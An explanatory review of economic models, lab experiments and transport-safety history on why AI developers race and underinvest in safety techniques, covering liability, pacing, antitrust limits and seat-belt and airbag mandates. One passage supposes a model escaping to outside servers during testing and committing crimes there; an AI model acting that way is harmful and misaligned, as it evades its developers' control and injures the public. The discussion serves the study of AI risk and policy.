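Competition for the prize and harm to people outside the industry are separate causes, and either can be enough to keep a technique out of use. The two-developer game includes competition but leaves out people outside the industry. Adding a loss of a million to them wouldn't change either developer's choice, and if the developers stopped competing, they would use the technique out of self-interest.

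External harm can leave a technique unused even without a contest. Suppose a coin toss decides which developer wins the prize, and the technique costs its user 5 in money instead of speed. A disaster costs each developer 20 and the public 1,000, and the technique again cuts its chance by 10 percentage points. The technique is then worth 2 to the developer that uses it, 4 to both developers together and 104 to everyone. Because it costs 5, neither developer uses it, and they wouldn't use it even if they merged. An agreement within the industry could end a contest, but it wouldn't lead these two developers to use the technique.

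*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) separates the two causes in a model of when firms release an AI system. A firm can release its system at once or test it first and release it later. If the system turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays for part of the damage and others bear the rest. The first firm to release keeps a larger share of the later market.

One version of their model assumes that testing finds every fault and that the two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each of two periods. An unsafe one costs the firm 1 and then leaves the market, and losses to the public aren't counted. The chance that the systems are unsafe is 52%, so releasing one untested loses a little money on average in the first period. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps 80% of the market when its rival arrives. If both firms test first,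 each can expect 0.24. If both release at once, each can expect 0.22. But a firm that releases early while its rival tests can expect about 0.34, leaving the rival about 0.10. Both firms therefore release untested systems, although each would earn more if both tested first.

Liability is the usual remedy for external harm. In this model it shouldn't normally equal the full damage, because the firm doesn't receive the full benefit either. If consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm does, a single firm makes the socially best choice when it pays half of the damage. Competing firms may still release too early under that rule. Liability can restrain them too, but it may have to be higher than for a firm without rivals. In the example, a firm would have to owe about 1.5 instead of 1 for an unsafe system before waiting became its best choice whatever its rival did. Choi and colleagues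 think direct regulation may be justified, since policymakers have few ways to reduce the advantage of being first. In their model, firms can also wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the other's release.

Tan also treats liability and the prize separately, proposing liability to make unsafe deployment more expensive and prize-sharing to make being first less urgent. In Tan's model, liability alone is enough if it reaches twice the loss each of the two players would suffer. Tan concedes that nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but argues that liability would still deter developers, because the same failure could cause a smaller disaster that people survive and sue over, and the developer can't tell in advance which it will be.

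In Bova and colleagues' version of Armstrong's race, all the teams promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes, which makes losing less painful. If the winner in the two-team example gives away half of its profits, and the teams regard a donation as only 20% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56 and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.59 because far fewer races end in disaster. But the teams must all believe that the winner will pay, and a company with the first powerful AI might be hard to take to court.

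A developer can also underinvest in safety because other companies receive the benefit. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates. Tsoy considers problems such as toxic output and misinformation, so this underinvestment doesn't depend on a race or a catastrophe.

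### How much a race speeds things up

Gan (2026) tries to quantify both causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers.

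In Gan's model, the danger increases with the AI's capability and with the speed of progress. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches the most dangerous stages, but it is also exposed to the danger for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three developers. Finishing earlier improves a developer's own chance at a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

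Gan compares racing with a rule that sets the same research share for all three developers, at the level that is best for them as a group.

| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Common rule that may add at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **No contest for the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
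| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The full common rule nearly stops capability research, and enforcing that would be extraordinary. The version limited to a year's delay is closer to what a government might try, and it removes 28 of the 69 percentage points.

The gap arises because a racing developer needs a larger reduction in risk to justify another month of delay than is needed under the common rule. Gan measures the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, which is 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers this hazard by 0.0025, enough to make up for getting the rewards a month later. A racing developer needs its own delay to lower the hazard by about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of the difference, 0.005 is because two-thirds of the benefit from its caution goes to the other two developers, and 0.075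 is because it would lose ground in the contest.

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single developer cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because they expect competitors to slow down in response to a company that can credibly commit to going slower. In Gan's model, the response depends on the prize, and rivals may speed up slightly if the prize is small.

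Compulsory safety spending also reduces risk less if developers can still choose how much computing power to spend on research. If every developer has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1%. The difference arises because racing developers respond to the safety requirement by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. For similar reasons, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, not to slow the race. The size of the developers' response is doubtful, because spending 25% on safety and 75% on research leaves no computing power for customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs, but a real company would need it.

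Better techniques have a similar side effect, because developers respond to them by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, developers instead raise their research share to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tried, the extra speed of racing developers cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Technical work therefore still helps in this model without any governance, which contradicts the strong version of the dependence claim.

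More developers make the race faster. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers and 81% with four. If each new developer adds a fixed amount of danger, instead of taking a share of a fixed total, developers may spend less on research as their number grows. The total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

In Gan's model, the race would stop if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each would want the pace set by the common rule. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information made things worse, because their teams learn only how far ahead a rival is, while Gan's receive the rival's discoveries. Gan admits that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

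### What Gan put in

Gan's risk figures are inputs to a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies all come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group said it was "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and gave the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan also used the group's figure of 40% for the risk under a strict safety regime to work out how productive safety research is. Gan's results of 69 months and 6% depend on these inputs.

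The group's own proposal would limit speed. Its example combines a 25% minimum for safety research with a 70% minimum for outside customers, which leaves at most 5% for research on capabilities.

Gan assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that choice. The contest therefore accounts for any speed that the other motives don't. Its share of the added risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each developer count all the danger its own research adds closes only 39%. The average is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, which makes external harm the larger cause.

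Gan counts only the external harm that developers do to one another. The common rule is therefore what three companies would choose for themselves if they could trust each other. A rule made for the public might be stricter, because the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, or looser, because Gan also leaves out what consumers gain from better AI.

Gan also uses the same number for the real risk and the risk developers believe there is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, developers in the model would spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. Ending the contest might therefore do little to slow a company that believes the risk is 5%.

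## Economic models of when a developer's own interest is enough

A developer also has selfish reasons to make its systems safe. Customers may leave after a product fails, injured people may sue, and a global catastrophe could destroy the company too. If the developer expects to lose enough in these ways, it will use a safety technique even if nothing requires it.

### What customers, courts and regulators reward

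*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, examined three outside forces that usually give companies a reason to make safe products: the market, liability law and regulation. The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote that these forces appeared weaker for AI companies than for companies in other industries. They also asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that older industries already have to pay for more of the harm their failures cause.

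The market rewards safety only if customers can recognise it. If a model fails disastrously once in every 100 billion requests and its developer handles a billion requests a day, there will be a disaster about every 100 days. But a business that sends the model 1,000 requests a day would wait about 270,000 years, on average, to see one in its own work. Customers can learn from failures elsewhere, but if a failure is irreversible, they learn too late. The developer may not know about the danger either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input.

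Liability is weak when many companies contribute to a harm, such as a general loss of trust in online information, or when the victims are future generations, who can't sue. Regulators need to understand a difficult technology, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. If one system suddenly put its developer years ahead of competitors, customers and courts might not react in time.

Askell and colleagues mostly treated companies as if they cared only about profit, which they considered a pessimistic simplification. They also acknowledged that being first may not be much of an advantage, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before committing.

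They argued that companies in a race are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other and gain a lot when all of them are careful. Cooperation is also more likely if a company loses little by being careful alone, gains little by cutting corners alone, and loses a lot if everyone cuts corners. In the two-developer game described earlier, skipping the technique was the better choice whatever the rival did, so trust couldn't help. But suppose a developer's payoff is 50 if both are careful, 20 if neither is, 40 if it alone cuts corners and 10 if it alone is careful. Being careful is then the better choice if the developer is more than 50% sure that its rival will be careful too. If customers reward careful companies enough to raise the payoff for being careful alone from 10 to 15, the developer needs to be only about 33% sure.

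### Safety that customers notice

In Tsoy's model, several businesses build on one company's language model, and competition between them can reward safety. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency can lower its costs and take business from its competitors by collecting data and training its chatbot to make fewer mistakes. Because part of each agency's gain is its competitors' loss, the agencies spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole.

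Suppose five agencies sell fairly similar products and do most of the safety training themselves, and that doubling the training data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency uses about 53% more safety data than would maximize the industry's profit. But it uses about 17% less than it would if there were only two agencies, because it sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. More competition can therefore mean less safety spending, even while the agencies spend more than their joint interest requires.

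In the main version of the economic model, by contrast, accidents cost the company that supplies the AI model nothing directly, and it profits from safety only by negotiating higher fees. The agencies together might be willing to pay for more safety work, but the supplier never receives that payment because each agency negotiates separately. This result is the more relevant one for frontier developers, because they supply AI models to other businesses.

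Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks from the model, in which extra safety training never makes the system less useful. The results therefore can't show whether competition would lead a developer to accept a less useful system to prevent a catastrophe.

Some people expect the tax to be negative for many important techniques, so that developers will adopt them to stay competitive. Their main example is training on human feedback, which made InstructGPT popular and which nearly all leading developers now use. They compare alignment to solar power, which people once paid extra for on ethical grounds and which is now often the cheapest option. Businesses that sell tools for monitoring AI could also attract investment and train more safety specialists. On this view, researchers can get a technique adopted by making customers want it, and public funding can help while it is still expensive.

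One counterargument is that making a product reliable for customers protects against catastrophe only if the same technique prevents both product failures and catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt other people. A developer that stops its chatbot from inventing facts gains a substantial advantage over its rivals. But if a model escapes to outside servers during testing and commits crimes there, no customer has bought a faulty product, so a developer that spends money to prevent this may have nothing to show customers for it. Some supporters of the negative tax concede that today's commercially useful techniques are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems.

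### When fear of disaster can stop a race

A developer might still take precautions that customers can't see, because it fears the catastrophe itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models when that fear would make two profit-seeking firms slow down. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents what safety research and institutions can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance. Disaster is possible only while at least one firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, and would end both firms' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

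The firms can race at full speed, or they can "pace", which means advancing together along the threshold. To see what determines their choice, suppose the threshold rises at half the firms' full speed. Suppose also that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 60% a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 40%. For simplicity, assume the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold.

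If both firms pace, each gives up half of its net growth of 20%, or 10 points a year. If a leading firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up half of 60%, or 30 points. The firms' behaviour depends on how the yearly rate of disaster compares with these two costs:

| Rate of disaster above the threshold | Which behaviour can last |
|---|---|
| **Below 10% a year** | Racing |
| **10% to 30% a year** | Racing or pacing |
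| **Above 30% a year** | Pacing |

Below 10%, each firm earns more from a race than from pacing, even though the race might destroy it. At 20%, both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. The model doesn't predict whether the firms will pace or race at this level, so trust between them matters. Above 30%, a leading firm gains by waiting at the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows down.

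These cut-offs exclude harm to the public, because the firms count only their own lost profits. At a disaster rate of 9% a year, the firms in the example would race, although the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 59%. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain firms when the danger is extreme but fail to restrain them at lower levels that most people would still find intolerable. Firms that counted some of the public's losses would be more willing to pace.

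When safety progresses faster, firms give up less by pacing. If the threshold rises at 80% of full speed, the cut-offs fall to 4% and 12%, so racing can no longer last at a disaster rate of 20%. But in the version of the model where danger grows steadily with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because firms don't get as far ahead of the threshold. If the danger grows slowly enough, racing remains possible even when safety progresses at close to full speed. In the example, if firms discount future profits at 30% a year, this happens when each year of full-speed progress beyond the threshold adds less than 6 percentage points to the yearly rate of disaster.

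Firms that are already above the threshold have less reason to stop, because while they wait for safety to catch up, their profits don't grow and their existing systems remain dangerous. With the original numbers and a disaster rate of 20%, two equally advanced firms will wait only if safety can catch up within about 19 months. Self-interest is therefore least likely to make firms wait when safety research is furthest behind.

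Pacing also depends on each firm seeing what the other does. If new models stay hidden until release, a firm can race in secret and keep its lead after its rival finds out. In the example, pacing can survive a delay in discovery of almost three years when the disaster rate is 20%, but only about six months when it is 12%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track research inside companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay. In this version, a hidden model poses no danger until its release, so the calculation leaves out accidents with systems that a company uses only internally.

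The model is also more informative about slowing down than about adopting particular techniques. It assumes that safety improves at a fixed rate at no cost to the firms, and that both firms know how dangerous it is to go faster.

### What a company and its managers can lose

A company can't lose more in a catastrophe than it owns. Suppose a company is worth $50 billion, and a technique that costs $2 billion would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one percentage point. The technique is worth $10 billion to everyone but only $0.5 billion to the company, so the company won't use it. Doubling the size of the catastrophe wouldn't change that decision, and neither would stricter liability, because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect, and evidence that compulsory insurance can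 help.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, nevertheless doubts that limited assets are the main problem for the largest AI developers. Using 2025 figures, Trout concluded that companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay $20 billion in damages, while many start-ups might not be able to. Trout also guessed that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. But $20 billion is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, and a catastrophe could cost far more. A loss of several trillion dollars would exceed the net assets of even the largest companies Trout considered.

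If a company fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. This can make them more careful, unless they think the company is more likely to fail for some other reason. For example, a start-up might have a 1% chance of a ruinous accident and a 20% chance of running out of money. If a safety measure halves the first risk but delays a product, raising the second to 22%, the start-up's chance of survival falls from 79.2% to 77.6%. Even owners who care only about its survival would then skip the measure. They have even less reason to adopt it if they expect the government to rescue an important company after a disaster.

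The people who make these decisions may have even less at stake. A manager who stays for four years has about a 2% chance of facing a disaster that happens once in 200 years, while the cost of preventing it reduces every year's results. Trout adds that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Insurance could correct some of this by replacing a remote loss with a regular premium, if the insurer charges careful companies less.

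### Agreeing to slow down

Developers who would all prefer to pace but don't trust one another could make an agreement, but American competition law may prevent it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and that when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A contract to pause development after a model fails a safety test might count as an agreement of this kind.

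A developer that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because it hasn't made an agreement with a competitor. Courts have also declined to treat tacit coordination as an illegal agreement, so firms that watch and respond to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, may face less legal risk than firms that promise each other to do the same thing. Developers could instead each sign a contract with the same outside auditor, promising to pause if any developer's model fails a test. Felstead thinks this could still look like a joint limit on output, although an independent auditor and objective tests would make it easier to defend.

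Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing safety methods or testing each other's models, because courts would usually weigh the benefits of such work against any harm to competition. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. But uncertainty about the law can still discourage companies from working together, and in 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what it allows.

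Developers could lawfully pause together if a law or regulation required it. Government backing may also make an industry's own rules more effective. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, with the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose serious penalties.

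## Experiments in which people choose between speed and safety

The developers in these models know what each choice is worth to them and take the better one. People may be less consistent when they face a similar choice for real money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to act as rival companies that could develop a technology safely or quickly.

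### The game behind the experiment

Han, Pereira and colleagues had already modelled such a race in *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers compete to complete a fixed number of steps and win a large prize. Precautions cost money and take time. A developer that skips them moves s times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out its gains. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, so it predicts which behaviour will spread.

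*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results of a model in which developers race for a prize and can go faster by skipping safety precautions. Let p be the chance of disaster for a developer that never takes precautions, and let s be how many times as fast a developer is without them. When the prize is close and worth far more than anything earned on the way, developers are better off if they all take precautions whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, but precautions spread only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers skip precautions even though they would all earn more by taking them, so a rule could help. Above 78%, developers take precautions without being required to. The lower threshold counts only the developers' own earnings, so in the model a 30%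 chance of disaster counts as worth running no matter how many outsiders it would hurt.

If the prize is far off, income from intermediate products matters more, and customers may abandon a developer they catch cutting corners. With the payoffs Cimpeanu and colleagues use and an even chance of catching a developer that cuts corners in each round, precautions spread at any level of risk, even when the risk is so low that the developers would earn more without them. In their simulations, precautions spread more easily when a few developers have many more connections than the rest, which suggests that a regulator could achieve a lot by influencing those few.

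### How people played it

Domingos and Han recruited their players online and paired them at random. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's earlier choices and current position. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Players couldn't know which round would be the last, so they couldn't plan to switch to Unsafe just before the end.

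Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival chose. The player who had taken the most steps won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner, unlike the loser, might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

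Over nine rounds, the average length by these rules, players who never change their choice can expect the following earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the 10% group, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. In the other groups, two reckless players do much worse than two careful ones, but a careful player with a reckless rival does even worse. If these were the only strategies, players in the 60% and 90% groups would do best by matching their rivals, so it would matter whether they trusted their rivals to be careful.

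Real players can mix the two choices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. If a rival always plays Safe, a player can win by half a step with a single Unsafe choice. In the 60% group, that choice carries a risk of less than 7% and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 103.

### The predictions that failed

In May 2024, before collecting any data, Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses and the tests they planned to run. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each person's general attitude to risk to predict how often that person played Unsafe.

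The results supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. To measure attitudes to risk, Domingos and Han had asked each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

Registering a prediction in advance, or preregistration, matters because researchers who try enough comparisons will usually find an apparent effect by chance. If they run 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A preregistered test can still mislead, but the researchers can't have picked it because it came out well. Exploratory results, which researchers find by looking through the data afterwards, may well be true but need a new experiment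 to test them.

Risk may have made a difference even though the prediction about it failed. Individual players varied so much that a true gap of about six percentage points in either direction could easily have produced these averages. The groups also played at different times and differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. If nationality or timing affected play, it could have hidden a small effect of risk or made one appear.

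Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't playing as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses the comparison with the other groups.) The difference from each of the other groups is barely statistically significant, and it disappears in the analyses that control for nationality and other characteristics. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, so the simple comparison is a poor guide to the effect of risk.

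### Copying a rival and falling behind

The exploratory analyses cover 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds were more than twice as high, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 70% in the chance of choosing Unsafe.

Part of the link between a player's choice and the rival's last choice may come from the rival copying the player. If one player nearly always chooses Unsafe and the rival copies, the rival's last choice will predict the player's next one without having influenced it. Domingos and Han therefore warn against interpreting their estimates as causal. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows some pairs to choose Unsafe more often overall than others, the link is weaker and narrowly misses statistical significance. An experimenter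 could find out whether a rival's choices influence people by pairing them with a computer that chooses Safe or Unsafe at random.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, the leaders played Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

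The rules could also produce the effect even if players did not fear losing. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with little hope of catching up could collect the extra 1.4 units a round at almost no risk. A real company's systems can cause accidents even if it is losing the race.

Domingos and Han then built a model with four simple strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. If players strongly favour whatever earns more, the model predicts Unsafe play in nearly every round at a maximum risk of 10% and in almost none at 90%. The actual rates of Unsafe play were 64% and 56%. The model came close to these rates only when they assumed that people made many random choices and only weakly favoured the strategies that earned more. Domingos and Han had also chosen the strategies after seeing the results, so the fit is not independent evidence that people used them.

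The gap between predicted and actual behaviour matters for liability and other incentives that work by making recklessness expensive. In this game, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% greatly reduced what a reckless winner could expect to keep, but it had no visible effect on behaviour. However, players were paid only £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of at most £5. People may calculate more carefully when a mistake would ruin them, and a company can hire others to do it.

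### What the game leaves out

Every player had a rival, and the competition worked the same way in all three groups, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful. Some players may have chosen Unsafe only because it earned more in each round, and might have done the same alone. A comparison group without rivals would help separate that motive from the effect of competition.

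A setback also harmed only the winner, so the game doesn't model harm to others. People might take more care if their choices could hurt a stranger, though managers who answer to investors might not.

Choosing Safe protected the player's own winnings, so the 42% of choices that were Safe aren't much evidence that developers would protect the public voluntarily. In the 10% group that protection was worth little, yet players still chose Safe more than a third of the time, perhaps because they disliked the word "Unsafe", misjudged the odds or chose carelessly. Two people with two minutes for each decision are also very different from a company in which engineers, lawyers and executives argue over a launch.

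### Adding a rule, a fine or a promise

Domingos and Han didn't test any intervention. They suggest that later experiments add commitments, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown, but no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare how people play an AI race with and without one of these measures. It is therefore still unknown how much a rule would change human players' behaviour.

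The payoffs give some idea of how large a fine would have to be. A fine of 1.4 units for each Unsafe choice would cancel what a player gains in that round, but not the better chance of winning the prize. In the 60% group, a player whose rival always chose Safe would gain about 44 units from one Unsafe choice. To deter a player who cared only about money, the fine would have to be at least that large, or about 88 units if the organisers caught only half of the Unsafe choices. A regulator that set fines by what a company saves on testing could likewise set them too low, because the company may care much more about launching first.

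A promise might work differently if rivals slow down when one company credibly commits to caution, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect. The players tended to choose Safe after a rival had done so, but this fits the prediction only loosely, because a player who chose Safe in one round could still choose Unsafe in the next and so hadn't committed to anything.

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses them in a game between developers, users and regulators, partly because AI systems may be able to imitate human choices. Such games are cheap to repeat under many sets of rules, so they are useful for choosing what to test on people. The results are weak evidence of what a company would do, since a language model has no money or career at stake and its training data may include descriptions of similar games.

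### Role-playing a race

Role-play exercises include much of what the two-player game omits. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early one, which its designers had run 30 times. Participants take on roles and act out a possible future as realistically as they can. The designers wanted to explore plausible futures, find the decisions those futures depend on, educate people, and encourage shared visions of beneficial AI.

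Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game. Players act for companies such as Alphabet and Baidu, or for the United States and China, all racing to develop radically transformative AI. Unlike Domingos and Han's players, they can negotiate, and those playing companies must consider what a government might do. People playing such a game can discover moves that a simpler model leaves out, such as a government stopping a company that would have kept racing.

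These games are a much weaker guide to how often real developers would cut corners, because the organisers decide how fast AI improves, how dangerous it is and what each role can do. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a participant's account of another exercise, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Players who start from that assumption may treat safety as far more urgent than a company that expects slow progress. Similarly, if the organisers tell the American government's player to fear AI and give that player the power to stop it, a successful pause is weak evidence that a real government would attempt one.

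The title of the participant's account suggests that an exercise can also change people's minds, which may be valuable if they later make decisions about AI. But an exercise can be persuasive without being accurate. To find out whether a rule makes players more careful, organisers could run the same scenario with many groups, randomly assign some of them an enforceable safety agreement, and count how often the companies in each group skip a costly test.

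## Transport safety devices before and after mandates

For more than a century, railways and carmakers have been deciding whether to fit safety devices that no law requires, and regulators have counted many of the results. Green-Lowe's example of cars sold without seat belts comes from this history. Companies fitted several important devices before a law forced them to, but left others unused for decades. People who want governments to regulate AI are therefore wrong when they conclude, as they sometimes do, that companies fit such devices only when forced to by law.

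### Seat belts

Factory-fitted lap belts became an option on some American cars in 1956. A federal rule required belts in new cars from 1968, but by then most already had them in the front seats, partly because states such as Wisconsin had passed their own laws. Getting people to wear the belts took much longer.

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated how many lives belts, airbags and other devices saved each year. The study was for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. From 1978 to 1983 the devices saved a little over 4,000 lives a year, and the number hardly grew because belt use fell for a time. In 1984 New York became the first state to pass a law making adults wear belts, and others soon followed. The number of lives saved rose from 4,835 that year to about 11,300 in 1988. Kahane attributes the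 jump to these laws, which got millions of people to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

The devices would have saved about 3,900 more people in 1984 if they had prevented the same share of potential deaths as they did in 1988, though newer devices account for a little of the difference. By 2012, 86% of people wore belts. NHTSA estimated that belts saved 12,174 lives that year and would have saved another 3,031 if everyone had worn one. Similarly, an AI company that installs a monitor but ignores its alarms gets little protection from it.

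### Airbags

Airbags appealed to regulators when few people wore seat belts, because they protect people who forget or refuse to buckle up. Customers were less interested. General Motors offered airbags on some of its larger cars in the 1974 to 1976 model years and sold about 10,000, far fewer than it had prepared to make. Supporters of airbags blamed dealers for talking buyers out of them.

In 1977 the US government issued a rule that would have required carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically, starting with the largest 1982 models. Carmakers could use either airbags or seat belts that closed around the passenger on their own. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In October 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA withdrew the rule. It argued that carmakers now planned to use automatic belts in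 about 99% of cars, and that many people would detach them.

The insurer State Farm, which had an interest in fewer injuries, challenged the withdrawal. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. The Court described the industry's resistance to the airbag as "the regulatory equivalent of war". A new rule phased in automatic protection from the 1987 models, and in 1991 Congress passed a law that specifically required airbags by the end of the decade. Attitudes had changed by then. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard on its American-built cars around 1990, although automatic belts would still have satisfied the rule. By 2012, more than 90% of cars and light trucks on the road had frontal airbags.

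Delaying a rule by a year leaves one year's new cars without the device for as long as they last. The delay therefore leads to roughly as many deaths as the device would prevent in a year if every car had it. At 12,000 lives a year, the five years between the 1982 and 1987 models would have led to 60,000 deaths, which is almost certainly far too high because airbags save fewer additional lives once people wear belts. In Kahane's example, 1,000 unbelted drivers die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121 of them, belts another 369, and airbags a further 129. Kahane estimates that all frontal airbags saved 2,930 lives in 2012, and at that rate a five-year delay would have led to about 15,000 deaths. Even this lower figure applies only if carmakers would have fitted airbags, and nearly all of them were planning to use belts.

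The eventual rule also did some harm. Early airbags inflated hard enough to kill some children and small adults, partly because a federal crash test required them to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. NHTSA changed the test in 1997 so that carmakers could use less forceful airbags.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control senses when a vehicle is starting to skid and brakes individual wheels to keep it on course. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1997, and other makers of expensive cars soon followed. By the 2003 model year, 7.4% of new vehicles had it. By 2007 it was on more than half of new light trucks, which include pickups, SUVs and vans, but on fewer than a quarter of new cars.

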